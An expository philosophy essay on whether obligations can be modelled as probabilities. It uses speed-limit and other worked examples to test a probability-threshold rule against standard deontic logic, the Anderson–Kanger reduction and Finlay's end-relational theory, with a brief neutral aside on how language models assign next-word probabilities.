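# Can what ought to happen be modelled as a probability of what happens?

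## What would it mean to model an obligation as a probability?

An obligation is something a person has to do, whether because of a law, a promise or morality in general. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. Modelling obligations as probabilities would mean assigning these numbers to acts so that a reader could tell from the numbers alone which acts are required, permitted or forbidden. The idea is attractive because mathematicians largely agree on the rules of probability and statisticians can estimate probabilities from data, while people who disagree about obligations have no comparable rules or methods. It may also seem natural in English because "ought" can express both duty and likelihood.

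### Two uses of "ought"

"The train ought to be here by now" expresses an expectation based on the timetable and the clock, and if no train arrives, the expectation was mistaken. "You ought to keep your promise" expresses a duty, and it remains true even of someone who is certain to break the promise. The first sentence is descriptive (about what is the case) and the second is normative (about what ought to be the case).

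The same words can sometimes express either an obligation or an expectation. Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, gives the example "John ought to be here by 10". This states a moral duty if John has promised to come, and a legal duty if he is a juror in a trial that starts at ten. If he has a plane to catch, it is advice about his own interests. But a speaker might also mean only that John can be expected by 10, because the bus takes half an hour and it is now 9.30. Boylan doubts that "ought" is ambiguous by chance, as "bank" is, because words in other languages cover a similar range of meanings.

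High probability seems not to be enough for "ought" even in predictions, though it looks like a natural candidate for the shared meaning if the uses have one. A person with one ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, yet "I ought to lose the lottery" sounds wrong. Boylan discusses two further cases. In an office, each of 26 workers takes about one sick day a month, and "Alice should be in the office today" sounds fine. At a school, 26 students are competing for 25 parts in a musical. The one who misses out will get an email at midnight, and the rest have promised to be in the gym at seven the next morning. Here "Anna should be in the gym tomorrow at 7" sounds false as a prediction. Yet the probability that Anna will be there is about 96% (25 chances in 26), and the probability for Alice is about 95% (one absence in some 21 working days). Boylan's explanation is that the office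 figure is a guide to what is normal there, whereas the figure for the musical comes only from counting possibilities.

### Anscombe's shopping list

The standard illustration of the gap between the two uses comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both do their jobs, the two lists end up with the same items, as they do in the retelling in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*. A stranger couldn't tell from the contents which list was which.

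The difference shows when a list doesn't match the basket. If the shopping list says "butter" and the man has picked up margarine, he has made a mistake that he can't correct by changing the list. *Against representations with two directions of fit* quotes Anscombe on this point: "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". If the detective has written "butter" and the basket holds margarine, the record is wrong and the detective should correct it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because the basket has to fit the shopping list, while the detective's record has to fit the basket.

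*Against representations with two directions of fit* extends the contrast to road signs, with speed-limit signs on the shopper's side and speed indicators on the detective's. A 30 sign might have a display under it that shows the speed of each passing car. If a car passes at 36 and the display shows 36, the display is correct. The sign still shows 30, but the driver is at fault, not the sign. A log of the displayed speeds would be a detective's record, and so would any frequency calculated from it. A council could look at the log, decide that the limit was too low and put up a 40 sign, but that would be a new rule, and drivers logged above 30 would still have broken the old one.

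Philosophers disagree about how to explain the distinction, and some doubt that anyone has succeeded. On one account, the difference lies in how states of mind behave. A belief tends to give way when the evidence contradicts it, while a desire can persist. On another account, the difference lies in which side *ought* to change. On this second account, an "ought" applies to the detective too, because his record ought to match the basket. Likewise, forecasters ought to get their probabilities right, but they are still forecasting what will happen.

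### From "is" to "ought"

In *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a paragraph from *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that the moral writers he had read would reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly use "ought" or "ought not" in every statement. Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thought it mattered enormously. Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he thought the writers should explain how it could follow from statements of an entirely different kind. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual slogan for the passage, "No-Ought-From-Is", which means that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral words.

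Putting numbers into the premises does not make it possible to derive an "ought" from an "is". "Most drivers speed on this road" and "the next driver will speed with probability 0.8" are both "is" statements. To conclude that "the next driver ought to speed", one needs an extra premise such as "people ought to do what most people do". The argument is then valid, but the extra premise contains an "ought", and few people would accept it about speeding.

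If "ought" *meant* something about likelihood, there would be no new relation to explain, and moving from statements about what is likely to statements about what ought to happen would only be a change of vocabulary. So anyone who wants to reduce obligations to probabilities needs an account of what "ought" means, which more statistics will not supply.

### A hundred drivers

Suppose 100 drivers pass a point on a road with a 30 mph speed limit, and 80 of them are going faster than 30.

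Most uses of probability rest on three rules that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists them. No probability is less than 0. The probability that at least one of all the possible outcomes happens is 1. If two things cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. For a driver picked at random from the hundred, the probability of speeding is 0.8 and the probability of keeping to the limit is 0.2. These add up to 1 because every driver does exactly one of the two.

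Obeying these rules is not enough to make a quantity a probability. If we weigh the 100 cars and divide each weight by the total, the resulting shares obey all three rules, but nobody would conclude that a heavy car is a likely one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about mass, length and volume, and adds that a probability must also play the right part in people's thinking, for instance by bearing on how often things happen or how confident to be about them. So even if obligations obeyed the rules, we would need a further argument to show that they were probabilities.

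The figure 0.8 can be a frequency or a credence. As a frequency, it is the share of these drivers who speed, which does not depend on what anybody believes. As a credence, it is a person's degree of belief. Somebody who knows only that the next car is one of the hundred might reasonably be 80% confident that it is speeding, while a police officer who can see 36 on the display will be practically certain.

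A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The usual formula is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

If a camera further along the road catches 60 of the 80 speeders and each gets a fine, that leaves 40 drivers without one, 20 who sped and 20 who kept to the limit. The probability that a driver kept to the limit, given no fine, is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. Before fines are taken into account, the probability is only 0.2, which is the base rate. The order also matters, because the probability of no fine, given that a driver kept to the limit, is 1.

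### Four claims

"Obligations are a matter of probability" could mean at least four things. Each of them supports a different sentence about the drivers.

1. An obligation is a frequency. "Eighty drivers in 100 go over 30 here, so going over 30 is what a driver ought to do."
2. An obligation is a probability given some end or ideal. "A driver who does everything required of her is certain to stay within 30, so she ought to stay within 30."
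3. A person can have a credence in an obligation. "I am 90% sure that the limit here is 30, so I am 90% sure that I must not go faster."
4. Obligations depend on probabilities without being probabilities. "If a child steps out, I am more likely to kill her at 40 than at 30, so I ought to slow down."

The frequency claim implies that the 80 speeders do their duty and the other 20 neglect it, which is backwards. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024 when traffic was flowing freely, against 44% on motorways and 9% on single carriageways with the national speed limit. The Department warns that these are not estimates for the whole road network, because it leaves out places where junctions, hills, sharp bends or cameras might slow drivers down. The figures show what drivers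 choose when little stops them. If the frequency of an act measured the duty to do it, the duty to obey the limit would be far stronger on the single carriageways, where 91% comply, than on the motorways, where 56% do. Nobody interprets the figures that way, and compliance is itself measured against a limit that is already given. *Deontic Logic*, a textbook chapter on the logic of obligation, describes a more extreme case, a world where the law requires people to drive on the right and everyone drives on the left. Everyone there is breaking the law, which the frequency claim has no way to describe. The claim is more plausible for customs such as queueing, which might stop binding anyone if everyone gave them up.

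Conditioning on an ideal gives the right answer in the road example. Let *d*, the ideal condition, be that a driver has done everything required of her, and suppose that 15 of the 20 drivers who kept to the limit also had their insurance in order and their phones put away. The probability of keeping to the limit given *d* is 0.15 / 0.15, which is 1. It would still be 1 if 99 of the 100 drivers were speeding, provided that the other one met every requirement. But somebody has to know what the law requires before working out who satisfies *d*, so the calculation relies on a norm already built into the condition. If all 100 speed, *d* has a frequency of 0 and the formula gives no answer. A credence can avoid this problem, since a person may think it possible that a driver will meet *d* even if none has done so yet.

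*Deontic Logic* traces a similar idea to Leibniz, who held that A ought to be the case if, necessarily, A is the case whenever all norms are satisfied. The standard modern system is closely related, since it counts an act as obligatory if it is done in every ideal possible world. An end, such as avoiding a fine, can also replace the ideal. In *Oughts and Ends*, Finlay (2021) builds a theory of "ought" from ends and probabilities.

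A credence in an obligation measures how sure a person is that the obligation exists. Suppose a branch half covers a speed limit sign, and a driver is 90% sure it shows 30. She is not under nine-tenths of an obligation, because the limit either is 30 or is not. Getting close enough to read the sign changes her credence without changing her obligation. Moral obligations are harder to treat this way, because some philosophers hold that moral judgements express emotions and are not, strictly, true or false, a view that Philosophy Now calls non-cognitivism. They would have to explain what a person who is 90% sure of a moral duty is 90% sure of.

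The sentence about the child is the least controversial of the four. The obligation depends on both the risk and a norm against endangering people, so Hume would not have objected. Philosophers disagree about whether the driver's probabilities count or those of somebody who knows more, and *Deontic Modal Expressions* (Dowell 2025), an overview of recent work on such words, includes "information sensitivity" among its topics.

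Only the claims about frequencies and about ends or ideals replace the obligation with a probability. Someone can reject both and still hold that people are more or less sure of their duties and that duties vary with risk. People probably overlook this less often than they make the reverse mistake, which is to conclude that a duty *is* a risk because it depends on one, as a driver's duty depends on the risk to a child.

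### Where language models come in

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of successive pieces gives the probability of a whole continuation. After "On a road with a 30 limit, drivers ought to", "slow down" will have one probability and "speed up" another. Both are probabilities of which words come next, given the text so far. A base model is trained only to predict text, so its probabilities follow what people tend to write, which may differ from what drivers do and from what they should do. A post-trained model has been trained further on examples, preferences or rewards, which moves its probabilities towards the answers that its developers or their raters favour. Its probabilities therefore depend partly on how people write and partly on somebody's view of how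 the model ought to answer, and we can't tell from a probability alone how much each contributed.

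## Do obligations obey the rules of probability?

Logicians also have rules for obligation that are precise enough to compare with Kolmogorov's. They most often study standard deontic logic, a reworking of a system that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951.

### Standard deontic logic

The system has one basic operator, O, where O(A) means "A is obligatory", and defines the other statuses in terms of it. A is forbidden if not doing A is obligatory, and optional if neither doing A nor not doing A is obligatory. A is permitted if not doing A is not obligatory, which is why logicians call obligation and permission duals. Every act is then exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden.

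The definitions copy an older scheme for necessity and possibility, in which a thing is possible exactly when its opposite is not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Deontic Logic* notes that people don't always do what is obligatory, whereas whatever is necessary is true.

Logicians use possible worlds to say when O(A) is true. A possible world is a complete history of events, and it is ideal if nothing in it violates the norms in question. A is obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, and permitted if it happens in at least one. The system also assumes that at least one ideal world exists. Four principles follow.

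- **Closure under logical consequence.** If A is obligatory and A entails B, then B is obligatory. A driver who has to stay under 25 has to stay under 30.
- **Agglomeration.** If A is obligatory and B is obligatory, then doing both is obligatory.
- **No conflicting duties.** A and not-A are never both obligatory, since no world contains both.
- **Logical truths are obligatory.** They hold in every world, so they hold in the ideal ones.

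The last of these is odd, and few people defend it for its own sake. Logicians mostly accept it because it makes the system easier to work with.

### The threshold rule

The simplest way to get obligations out of probabilities is to choose a number t and call A obligatory exactly when P(A) is at least t. This is the threshold rule. The same definitions as before then fix the other statuses. A is forbidden when P(not A) is at least t, which is the same as P(A) being at most 1 − t. With t at 0.95, the two systems line up like this:

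| Status of A | Standard deontic logic | Threshold rule, t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | A happens in every ideal world | P(A) is 0.95 or more |
| Optional | A happens in some ideal worlds but not others | P(A) is between 0.05 and 0.95 |
| Forbidden | A happens in no ideal world | P(A) is 0.05 or less |

The idea has a respectable relative in the theory of belief. According to the Lockean Thesis, a rational person believes something if and only if her credence in it is above some threshold. Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, worked out the logic of an operator that means "has a probability greater than c". They read it as belief, but they stress that their technical results do not depend on that reading, so the results apply just as well if we read the operator as "ought". (They require a probability above the threshold, not at it, which matters only for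 acts that land exactly on the number.)

### Where the two systems agree

Closure holds under the threshold rule. If A entails B, then B happens whenever A does, so P(B) is at least as high as P(A). Therefore, if P(A) reaches t, P(B) does too.

Conflicting duties are impossible if t is more than one half, because P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 and so can't both be greater than one half. If t were exactly one half, it would be obligatory both that a fair coin lands heads and that it lands tails.

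Logical truths have probability 1, so they come out obligatory, as they do in standard deontic logic. In both systems, it ought to be the case that it either rains or doesn't rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry raises the objection that nothing seems to have been obligatory before rational agents existed, which neither system allows. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* partly defends the result by suggesting that the sentence about rain may sound wrong only because it is pointless to say. Denying the sentence is also worse than accepting it, because by duality it would then be permissible that it neither rains nor doesn't rain.

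Van Eijck and Renne confirmed all of this for their operator and found that its logic is weaker than any logic of ideal worlds. They gave a complete list of its principles for a threshold of one half, but finding one for higher thresholds was still an open problem when they wrote.

The threshold rule agrees with standard deontic logic that duties never conflict, but this counts only partly in its favour. Suppose a man has promised Jones that he will meet him and, under pressure, has promised Smith that he won't. Many people would say that he now has two duties and has to break one of them. Standard deontic logic cannot describe his situation. If we add both duties anyway, it follows that every act is obligatory, including murder. Logicians call this deontic explosion. The threshold rule avoids the explosion because it never produces both duties at once, but its results are no more believable.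 If he is 97% likely to meet Jones, he has to meet him and is forbidden to keep his promise to Smith. If he is 60% likely to, neither promise binds him.

Defenders of the standard system reply that O stands for what a person ought to do all things considered. Someone who can either keep a lunch appointment or help a choking child has only one such duty, which is to help the child. This reply works less well when two conflicting promises matter equally. Defenders of the threshold rule can't use it at all, because a probability is not the result of considering which promise matters more.

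### Ten duties at once

Agglomeration is the first principle that the threshold rule breaks. Suppose a nurse has ten tasks on every shift and does each of them with probability 0.95. Suppose also that the tasks are independent, so that forgetting one makes her no more and no less likely to forget another. The probability that she does all ten is

0.95 × 0.95 × ... × 0.95 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Each task is obligatory, but doing all ten is optional. With 59 tasks, the probability of doing them all drops to about 0.049. This is below 0.05, so doing all the obligatory tasks is forbidden.

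The problem can arise even if the nurse's lapses aren't independent. If she has good shifts and bad shifts, and forgets everything on the bad ones, the probability that she does all ten tasks stays at 0.95, so she has a duty to do all ten. If she never forgets two things on the same shift, the probability falls to 0.50. Under this model, whether she has to do all ten therefore depends on how her lapses are distributed across shifts, which has nothing to do with what she owes her patients. Raising t solves the problem only if t reaches 1. Ten independent tasks at 0.99 have a joint probability of about 0.90.

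In standard deontic logic this can't happen, because if each task gets done in every ideal world, then all ten get done in every ideal world. So no choice of ideal worlds can reproduce the threshold rule. The textbook chapter has an exercise on a version of this, about belief with a threshold of 0.9.

Many philosophers welcome the failure of agglomeration for belief. In the preface paradox, a careful historian believes each claim in her book and also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. If beliefs had to agglomerate, she would be contradicting herself. Lissia and Sprenger (2024) argue in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox* that duties can fail to agglomerate in the same way. Their argument is the best defence of the threshold rule on this point.

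Their example is Laura, a historian whose perfectionism is ruining her daily life. Her therapist, who has an excellent record, tells her to leave one deliberate mistake in her new book. One mistake among so many claims will hardly affect the book's value, so, all things considered, she ought to put one in. But every claim in the book is important, so for any particular claim, her best choice is to report it correctly. If a person ought to do whatever is best on the evidence, then Laura ought to report the first claim correctly, and the second, and so on to the last, and she also ought to get one of them wrong. Agglomeration would combine these into a duty to do something impossible.

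The example may show that agglomeration has exceptions, but Laura's duties conflict, unlike the nurse's. The nurse can do all ten tasks, and nobody has asked her to forget one. Lissia and Sprenger want to restrict agglomeration rather than drop it, and some deontic logicians have built systems that suspend the usual principles only for duties that conflict. Under the threshold rule, agglomeration fails even for compatible duties, because people are a little unreliable.

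Related inferences also fail. Suppose a man ought to visit Tom, and ought to give Tom a letter if he visits. It seems to follow that he ought to give Tom the letter. Say he visits with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 he visits and forgets the letter. The probability that he either stays away or hands over the letter is then also 0.95, so both of the original duties reach the threshold. But he hands over the letter with probability only 0.90, which is below the threshold, so on this model he has no duty to hand it over.

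### Rare acts

So far the threshold rule has produced too few duties. Its worst fault is to produce far too many.

Suppose the probability that a person plays the oboe today is 0.001. The probability that she doesn't is 0.999, which is above 0.95, so not playing is obligatory and playing is forbidden. Anything else that few people do is also forbidden, such as keeping bees, learning Welsh or even giving a kidney to a stranger.

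The problem also affects ordinary acts, because almost any act is rare if we describe it in enough detail. Suppose a woman walks into an empty cinema with 100 seats and is equally likely to choose any of them. She is certain to sit down somewhere, so sitting down is obligatory. But she takes each seat with probability 0.01, so taking any given seat is forbidden. Standing is forbidden too, so every option she has is forbidden. Standard deontic logic rules this out because it assumes there is at least one ideal world. If sitting down is obligatory, she sits in some seat in that world, and so that seat is permitted.

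Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. With t at 0.9995 she may play the oboe, but rarer instruments are still forbidden, and any duty that people neglect more than once in 2,000 times no longer counts as a duty.

Deontic logic does not assume that an unusual act needs special permission, and neither does anyone who reasons about duties. Such an assumption would be repressive. The fault comes entirely from using the probability of the act itself to measure duty.

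### Duties that people break

The threshold rule also implies that people can never neglect a duty on a large scale. If t is 0.95, whatever is obligatory happens at least 95% of the time. So many drivers speed on British 30 mph roads that keeping to the limit there would be optional, and if every driver sped, keeping to it would be forbidden. The rule therefore excludes duties that nobody fulfils, although reformers have often thought they were pointing out such a duty.

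Treating the probability as a credence doesn't help, because it would imply that a man ought to break his promise if his friends know him well enough to be 99% sure that he will.

The formal problems vanish if the threshold t is 1. Agglomeration then holds, because things that are each certain are certain together. Playing the oboe is permitted, and so is every seat in the cinema. Van Eijck and Renne show that "has probability 1" obeys all the principles that standard deontic logic requires. But in their models every possible world has some probability above 0, so it also obeys the further principle that anything with probability 1 is true. Applied to duty, this means that whatever ought to happen does happen, so nobody ever does wrong.

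Deontic logic had a similar problem early on. In 1926 Ernst Mally published a formal system of obligation in which one could prove that a thing ought to be the case exactly when it is the case. McNamara's survey, also called *Deontic Logic*, describes this as "plainly self-defeating". Mally had noticed part of the problem, that whatever is obligatory in his system is true, and he reluctantly accepted it because he couldn't find a fault in his premises. Even von Wright's 1951 system could not state that somebody had broken a duty, because it had no formula that combined "A is obligatory" with "A does not happen". In both cases logicians fixed the system and kept the idea of a broken duty. The threshold rule has no equivalent repair, because lowering t below 1 brings back the problems in the oboe and nurse examples.

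### Optional and disputed acts

Suppose half the people in a town take the stairs at work and half take the lift, and nobody minds which. Suppose also that half the town eats meat on Fridays, while the other half thinks this is a sin and never does it. Both acts have a probability of 0.5, so both count as optional if obligation is modelled as probability. That one number can't distinguish taking the stairs, which everyone considers optional, from eating meat on Fridays, which the town disagrees about.

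We can tell the two cases apart by using more than one probability. If we split the town by religion, the probability of eating meat on a Friday is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, while the probability for the stairs stays at about 0.5 in both. But to make the right split, we already have to know which norms divide the town.

Standard deontic logic does little better here. It has only three classes, so "optional" has to cover very different acts. Attending a faculty meeting, or volunteering for a dangerous task that others could equally well do, may be optional without being a matter of indifference. The system also cannot represent a question the law does not yet address, such as, perhaps, whether a website could store people's searches before anyone legislated. But logicians have been able to add what was missing. They can use separate operators for law and morality, or one that means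 "according to this body of rules", which makes a disagreement between two codes easy to write down. They can also add a category for acts beyond the call of duty. Adding that category would not fix the threshold rule, which already classes the kidney donor's act as forbidden.

### Posting the letter or burning it

Some of the threshold rule's problems arise for any theory that accepts closure. In 1941 the Danish philosopher Alf Ross noticed a strange consequence of closure. "The letter is posted" entails "the letter is posted or burned", since an "or" statement is true if either part is. So if someone ought to post a letter, she ought to post it or burn it. This sounds as though she may choose between the two, and could do her duty by burning the letter.

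Because the threshold rule satisfies closure, it also leads to Ross's paradox. Say she posts the letter with probability 0.96 and burns it with probability 0.01. "Posts or burns" then has probability 0.97, so it is obligatory. If a higher probability meant a stronger duty, she would also have a stronger duty to post or burn the letter than to post it, which is slightly absurd.

Logicians disagree about how serious the paradox is. Some think it rests on an elementary confusion, because the duty to post or burn the letter follows from the duty to post it and does not replace that duty. Someone who burns the letter has still failed to post it. Others appeal to the way people talk. Nobody who knew that the letter had to be posted would say only that it had to be posted or burned, so when we hear this we assume that burning it is acceptable. Others reject closure, but Danielsson (2008) observes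 in *Alf Ross igen* that not much of von Wright's 1951 logic is left without it. He suggests that this might explain why so many people have worked so hard to make an odd-sounding inference seem normal.

Still, a deontic logician can reject closure. In neighbourhood semantics, a model lists which propositions are obligatory, and the list can include "she posts the letter" but leave out "she posts it or burns it". A defender of the threshold rule can't reject closure without giving up probability. If A entails B, then by the addition rule P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability that B happens without A. P(B) is therefore at least as high as P(A), so B meets any threshold that A meets.

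A similar puzzle affects permission. "You may have beer or wine" normally means that you may have beer and you may have wine, and you choose which. This inference, called free choice permission, doesn't follow in standard deontic logic, where "beer or wine" is permitted as long as at least one of them is. If we add it as a new principle, any one permission implies every other. If you may have beer, then you may have beer or wine, so by the new principle you may have wine, and the same argument works for any other act in place of having wine.

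Schulz (2005), in *A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission*, derives the free choice inference from the listener's assumption that the speaker is cooperative and knows what is allowed. Asher and Bonevac (2005), in *Free choice permission is strong permission*, think the inference comes from the meaning of permission, though they agree that further information can cancel it. Fusco (2015), in *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice*, proposes a single solution for free choice and Ross's paradox, starting from cases where what a person ought to do depends on what she in fact does.

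None of these was designed for probabilities, and the threshold rule does worse here than standard deontic logic. If a guest has beer with probability 0.04 and wine with probability 0.03, and never both, then "beer or wine" has probability 0.07 and is permitted, but beer and wine are each forbidden. In standard deontic logic, if "beer or wine" is permitted, then at least one of the drinks is permitted, though not necessarily both.

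### Chisholm's puzzle

Probability does better on a puzzle about what people ought to do after they have done something wrong. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the four-sentence puzzle in 1963.

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

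The four sentences could all be true, and none follows from the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* builds the same puzzle from a broken promise, and its sentences also look consistent.

The four sentences are inconsistent in standard deontic logic. By sentences 1 and 2, Jones goes in every ideal world, and tells them in every ideal world where he goes, so he ought to tell them. By sentences 3 and 4, he ought not to tell them. The system excludes such conflicts of duty.

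Rewriting the conditionals to avoid the conflict would stop the sentences from being independent. If sentence 3 becomes "it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them", it follows trivially from sentence 1. He goes in every ideal world, so any statement beginning "if he doesn't go" is automatically true there, including "if he doesn't go, he burns their house down". If sentence 2 becomes "if he goes, he ought to tell them", it follows just as trivially from sentence 4.

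Now suppose that the neighbours have asked Jones for help 1,000 times, and that he has behaved as follows.

| | Tells them he is coming | Doesn't tell them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | 950 | 10 | 960 |
| Doesn't go | 1 | 39 | 40 |

When t is 0.95, going is obligatory because its probability is 0.96. Given that he goes, he tells them with probability 950/960, or about 0.99. Given that he doesn't go, he keeps quiet with probability 39/40, or 0.975. These three figures match the first three sentences, and none determines either of the others. The fourth sentence is that today is one of the 40 occasions when he doesn't go.

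The probability that he tells them is 0.951 before we know whether he will go, and 0.025 once we know that he won't. So he ought to tell them at the start, and ought not to afterwards. These obligations don't contradict each other, because P(tells) and P(tells | doesn't go) are different quantities.

Beginning in the 1950s, several deontic logicians introduced a two-place conditional obligation, written O(B | A), with notation modelled on conditional probability. It means "if A, then B ought to be the case", and it is true when B happens in the best of the worlds where A happens, even if none of those worlds is ideal. The textbook chapter illustrates this with late tax returns. Missing the deadline is one violation and refusing to pay the fine is another, so in the best of the worlds where someone misses the deadline, she pays the fine.

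The new operator leaves open when a conditional duty turns into a plain one. Two rules of inference compete:

- **Factual detachment:** from A and O(B | A), infer O(B).
- **Deontic detachment:** from O(A) and O(B | A), infer O(B).

Using both kinds of detachment without restriction brings Chisholm's contradiction back. Deontic detachment implies that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, and factual detachment implies that he ought not to. Dowell reports that more people find the second conclusion convincing, so a common reaction is to keep factual detachment and drop deontic detachment. But factual detachment can also lead to wrong conclusions. If a man is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. We should not conclude that he has a duty to kill her gently merely because he will kill her, when he could still avoid killing her. Some logicians therefore allow factual detachment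 only once A is settled and nobody can change it.

Conditional probability fits this compromise fairly well. The fact that Jones won't go doesn't by itself change P(tells), which changes only when we condition on his not going and so treat it as settled. Deontic detachment works less well, because it runs into the nurse's problem again. If Jones goes with probability 0.95, and tells them with probability 0.95 when he goes, then the probability that he goes and tells them is only 0.9025. If he almost never tells them when he stays at home, the probability that he tells them falls short of the threshold.

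*Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) lists conditions that the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones put on conditional obligations, which let us check the match with probability more exactly. Their context X, a set of possible worlds, plays the role of A. One condition is that nothing impossible is ever obligatory. Another is that whether Y is obligatory in X depends only on the part of Y that lies inside X. Both hold if we call Y obligatory in X when P(Y | X) is at least t, the second because the formula for conditional probability uses only the overlap of Y and X. A third condition is that if Y and Z are obligatory in X, and the two are possible together there, then doing both is obligatory. This is agglomeration restricted to duties that don't clash, and the threshold rule fails it at any t below 1.

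The more basic difficulty is that the numbers come from how people behave. They fit Chisholm's sentences because, when Jones stays at home, he doesn't tell his neighbours he is coming. Suppose instead that he had told them to expect him on 39 of the 40 occasions when he stayed at home. Under this model, given that he doesn't go, he would be obliged to tell them that he will. By the same reasoning, if 19 killers in 20 are brutal, a killer ought to be brutal.

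So conditional probability has nearly the right form for duties that arise after a breach, unlike standard deontic logic with its single operator. But conditional probability depends on which of the remaining worlds are most common, while conditional obligation depends on which are best. To give the right probabilities, the condition has to include something about what is good or required, such as the ideal condition *d*, as well as the fact that Jones has stayed at home.

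## Can "ought" mean "likely, given an end"?

In the 1950s the logicians Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently defined what ought to happen as what necessarily happens if all requirements are met. Replacing necessity with probability gives a version of their definition that avoids the threshold rule's faults.

### The Anderson–Kanger reduction

Kanger took the ordinary logic of necessity and added one symbol, d, for the ideal condition that everyone has done everything required. He could then define "A is obligatory" as

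necessarily, if d then A.

A is permitted if d and A can be true together, and forbidden if A rules out d. McNamara's survey *Deontic Logic* shows that all of standard deontic logic follows once we assume that d is possible. For instance, if A and not-A were both obligatory, d would guarantee a contradiction, so d could not be true. Agglomeration also holds, because if d guarantees A and guarantees B, it guarantees both together.

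If whatever is necessary is also true, the reduction proves slightly more than standard deontic logic. Suppose d is true and A is obligatory. Then "if d then A" is true, so A happens. This holds for any A, so d guarantees that people fulfil all their obligations. It is therefore obligatory that people fulfil their obligations. That sounds reasonable, but standard deontic logic can't prove it.

### The probabilistic form

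We get the probabilistic form by replacing the guarantee with a conditional probability. A is obligatory if P(A | d) is 1, permitted if P(A | d) is above 0, and forbidden if P(A | d) is 0.

Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a probability above 0, and d is true in at least one of them. Call the worlds where d is true d-worlds. Then P(A | d) is 1 exactly when A is true in every d-world, because any d-world where A is false would make P(A and d) smaller than P(d). P(A | d) is above 0 exactly when A is true in at least one d-world. Standard deontic logic defines "obligatory" as true in every ideal world and "permitted" as true in at least one, so if the d-worlds are the ideal worlds, A is obligatory when P(A | d) is 1 and permitted when it is above 0.

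Here is an example with four worlds, in which the only requirement is to keep to a 30 limit.

| World | Probability | Is d true? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to 30 on the main road | 0.01 | Yes |
| Keeps to 30 on the back road | 0.19 | Yes |
| Speeds on the main road | 0.50 | No |
| Speeds on the back road | 0.30 | No |

The probability of keeping to 30, given d, is 0.20 / 0.20, or 1, so keeping to 30 is obligatory. The probability of taking the main road, given d, is 0.01 / 0.20, or 0.05, so taking the main road is permitted. If we swap the first two probabilities, the second result rises to 0.95, but taking the main road is still only permitted, as it would be at any probability above 0 and below 1.

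This is why the threshold rule's faults disappear. Playing the oboe is permitted as long as one person who does everything required might play it. The nurse must do all ten of her tasks, because she does all ten in every d-world. People can also break their duties on any scale, since the actual world need not be a d-world.

The match with standard deontic logic depends on having finitely many worlds. Suppose a guest has to arrive between nine and ten, and every exact moment in that hour is equally likely. Each moment then has probability 0, so each is forbidden, although she has to arrive at one of them.

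The probabilities also have to give some weight to worlds other than the actual one. If the actual world had probability 1 and d had a probability above 0, d would be true in the actual world and everything that happens would be obligatory. McNamara derives the equivalent result for necessity. If every truth is necessary, as determinists hold, the reduction makes an act obligatory exactly when it happens.

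All the normative content is in d. If d meant "everyone has kept the thieves' code", the same formula would make it obligatory to share the loot. McNamara points out that defining obligation by what is required looks circular. We could read d as "circumstances are ideal", but ideal circumstances might include heroic acts that nobody has a duty to perform. Anderson's constant meant something like "there is a liability to sanctions", and an act was obligatory if failing to do it necessarily brought that liability. This seems less circular, unless liability means that other people are *permitted* to impose the sanction. Anderson's definition also fits badly with duties that nobody has a right to enforce. Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, reads the constant as "the good thing", which is explicitly evaluative.

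### Finlay's theory

An end might do better than d, because we can describe an end, such as arriving on time, without words like "required" or "good". Finlay takes Hume's complaint about "ought" as a challenge to define the word in non-normative terms. He calls his answer the end-relational theory.

Finlay starts with predictions. He takes "it ought to rain tomorrow" to mean roughly that rain is more likely, in the circumstances, than any relevant alternative, so there is no fixed threshold. If the only alternative is a dry day, rain needs a probability above one half, but with more alternatives the likeliest might have a probability of only 0.4. People can also say "it ought to have rained today, but it didn't", so Finlay thinks such sentences state a probability and are only sometimes used to make a forecast.

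This starting point is open to doubt. In Boylan's example, a student named Anna is far more likely to be in the gym than not, yet "Anna should be in the gym" sounds false. Finlay offers his definition as a first approximation and expects the correct one to differ in significant ways. Any correction would also apply to his account of duties, which is built on the same definition.

Finlay reads "In order to earn money, you must have a job" as saying that you have a job in every possible world that fits the circumstances and in which you earn money. "In order to earn money" adds the end to the circumstances, and "must" keeps the meaning it has in "it must be raining". This reading is the Anderson–Kanger formula with an end in place of d.

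"Ought" works in the same way, except that it compares probabilities. "In order that e, it ought to be the case that p" means

P(p | C and e) > P(r | C and e), for every relevant alternative r,

where C stands for the circumstances. Finlay's example is Max, who is trying to evade arrest. He ought to mingle with the crowd if, given that he gets away, he is more likely to have mingled with the crowd than to have slipped out of the back door or done anything else.

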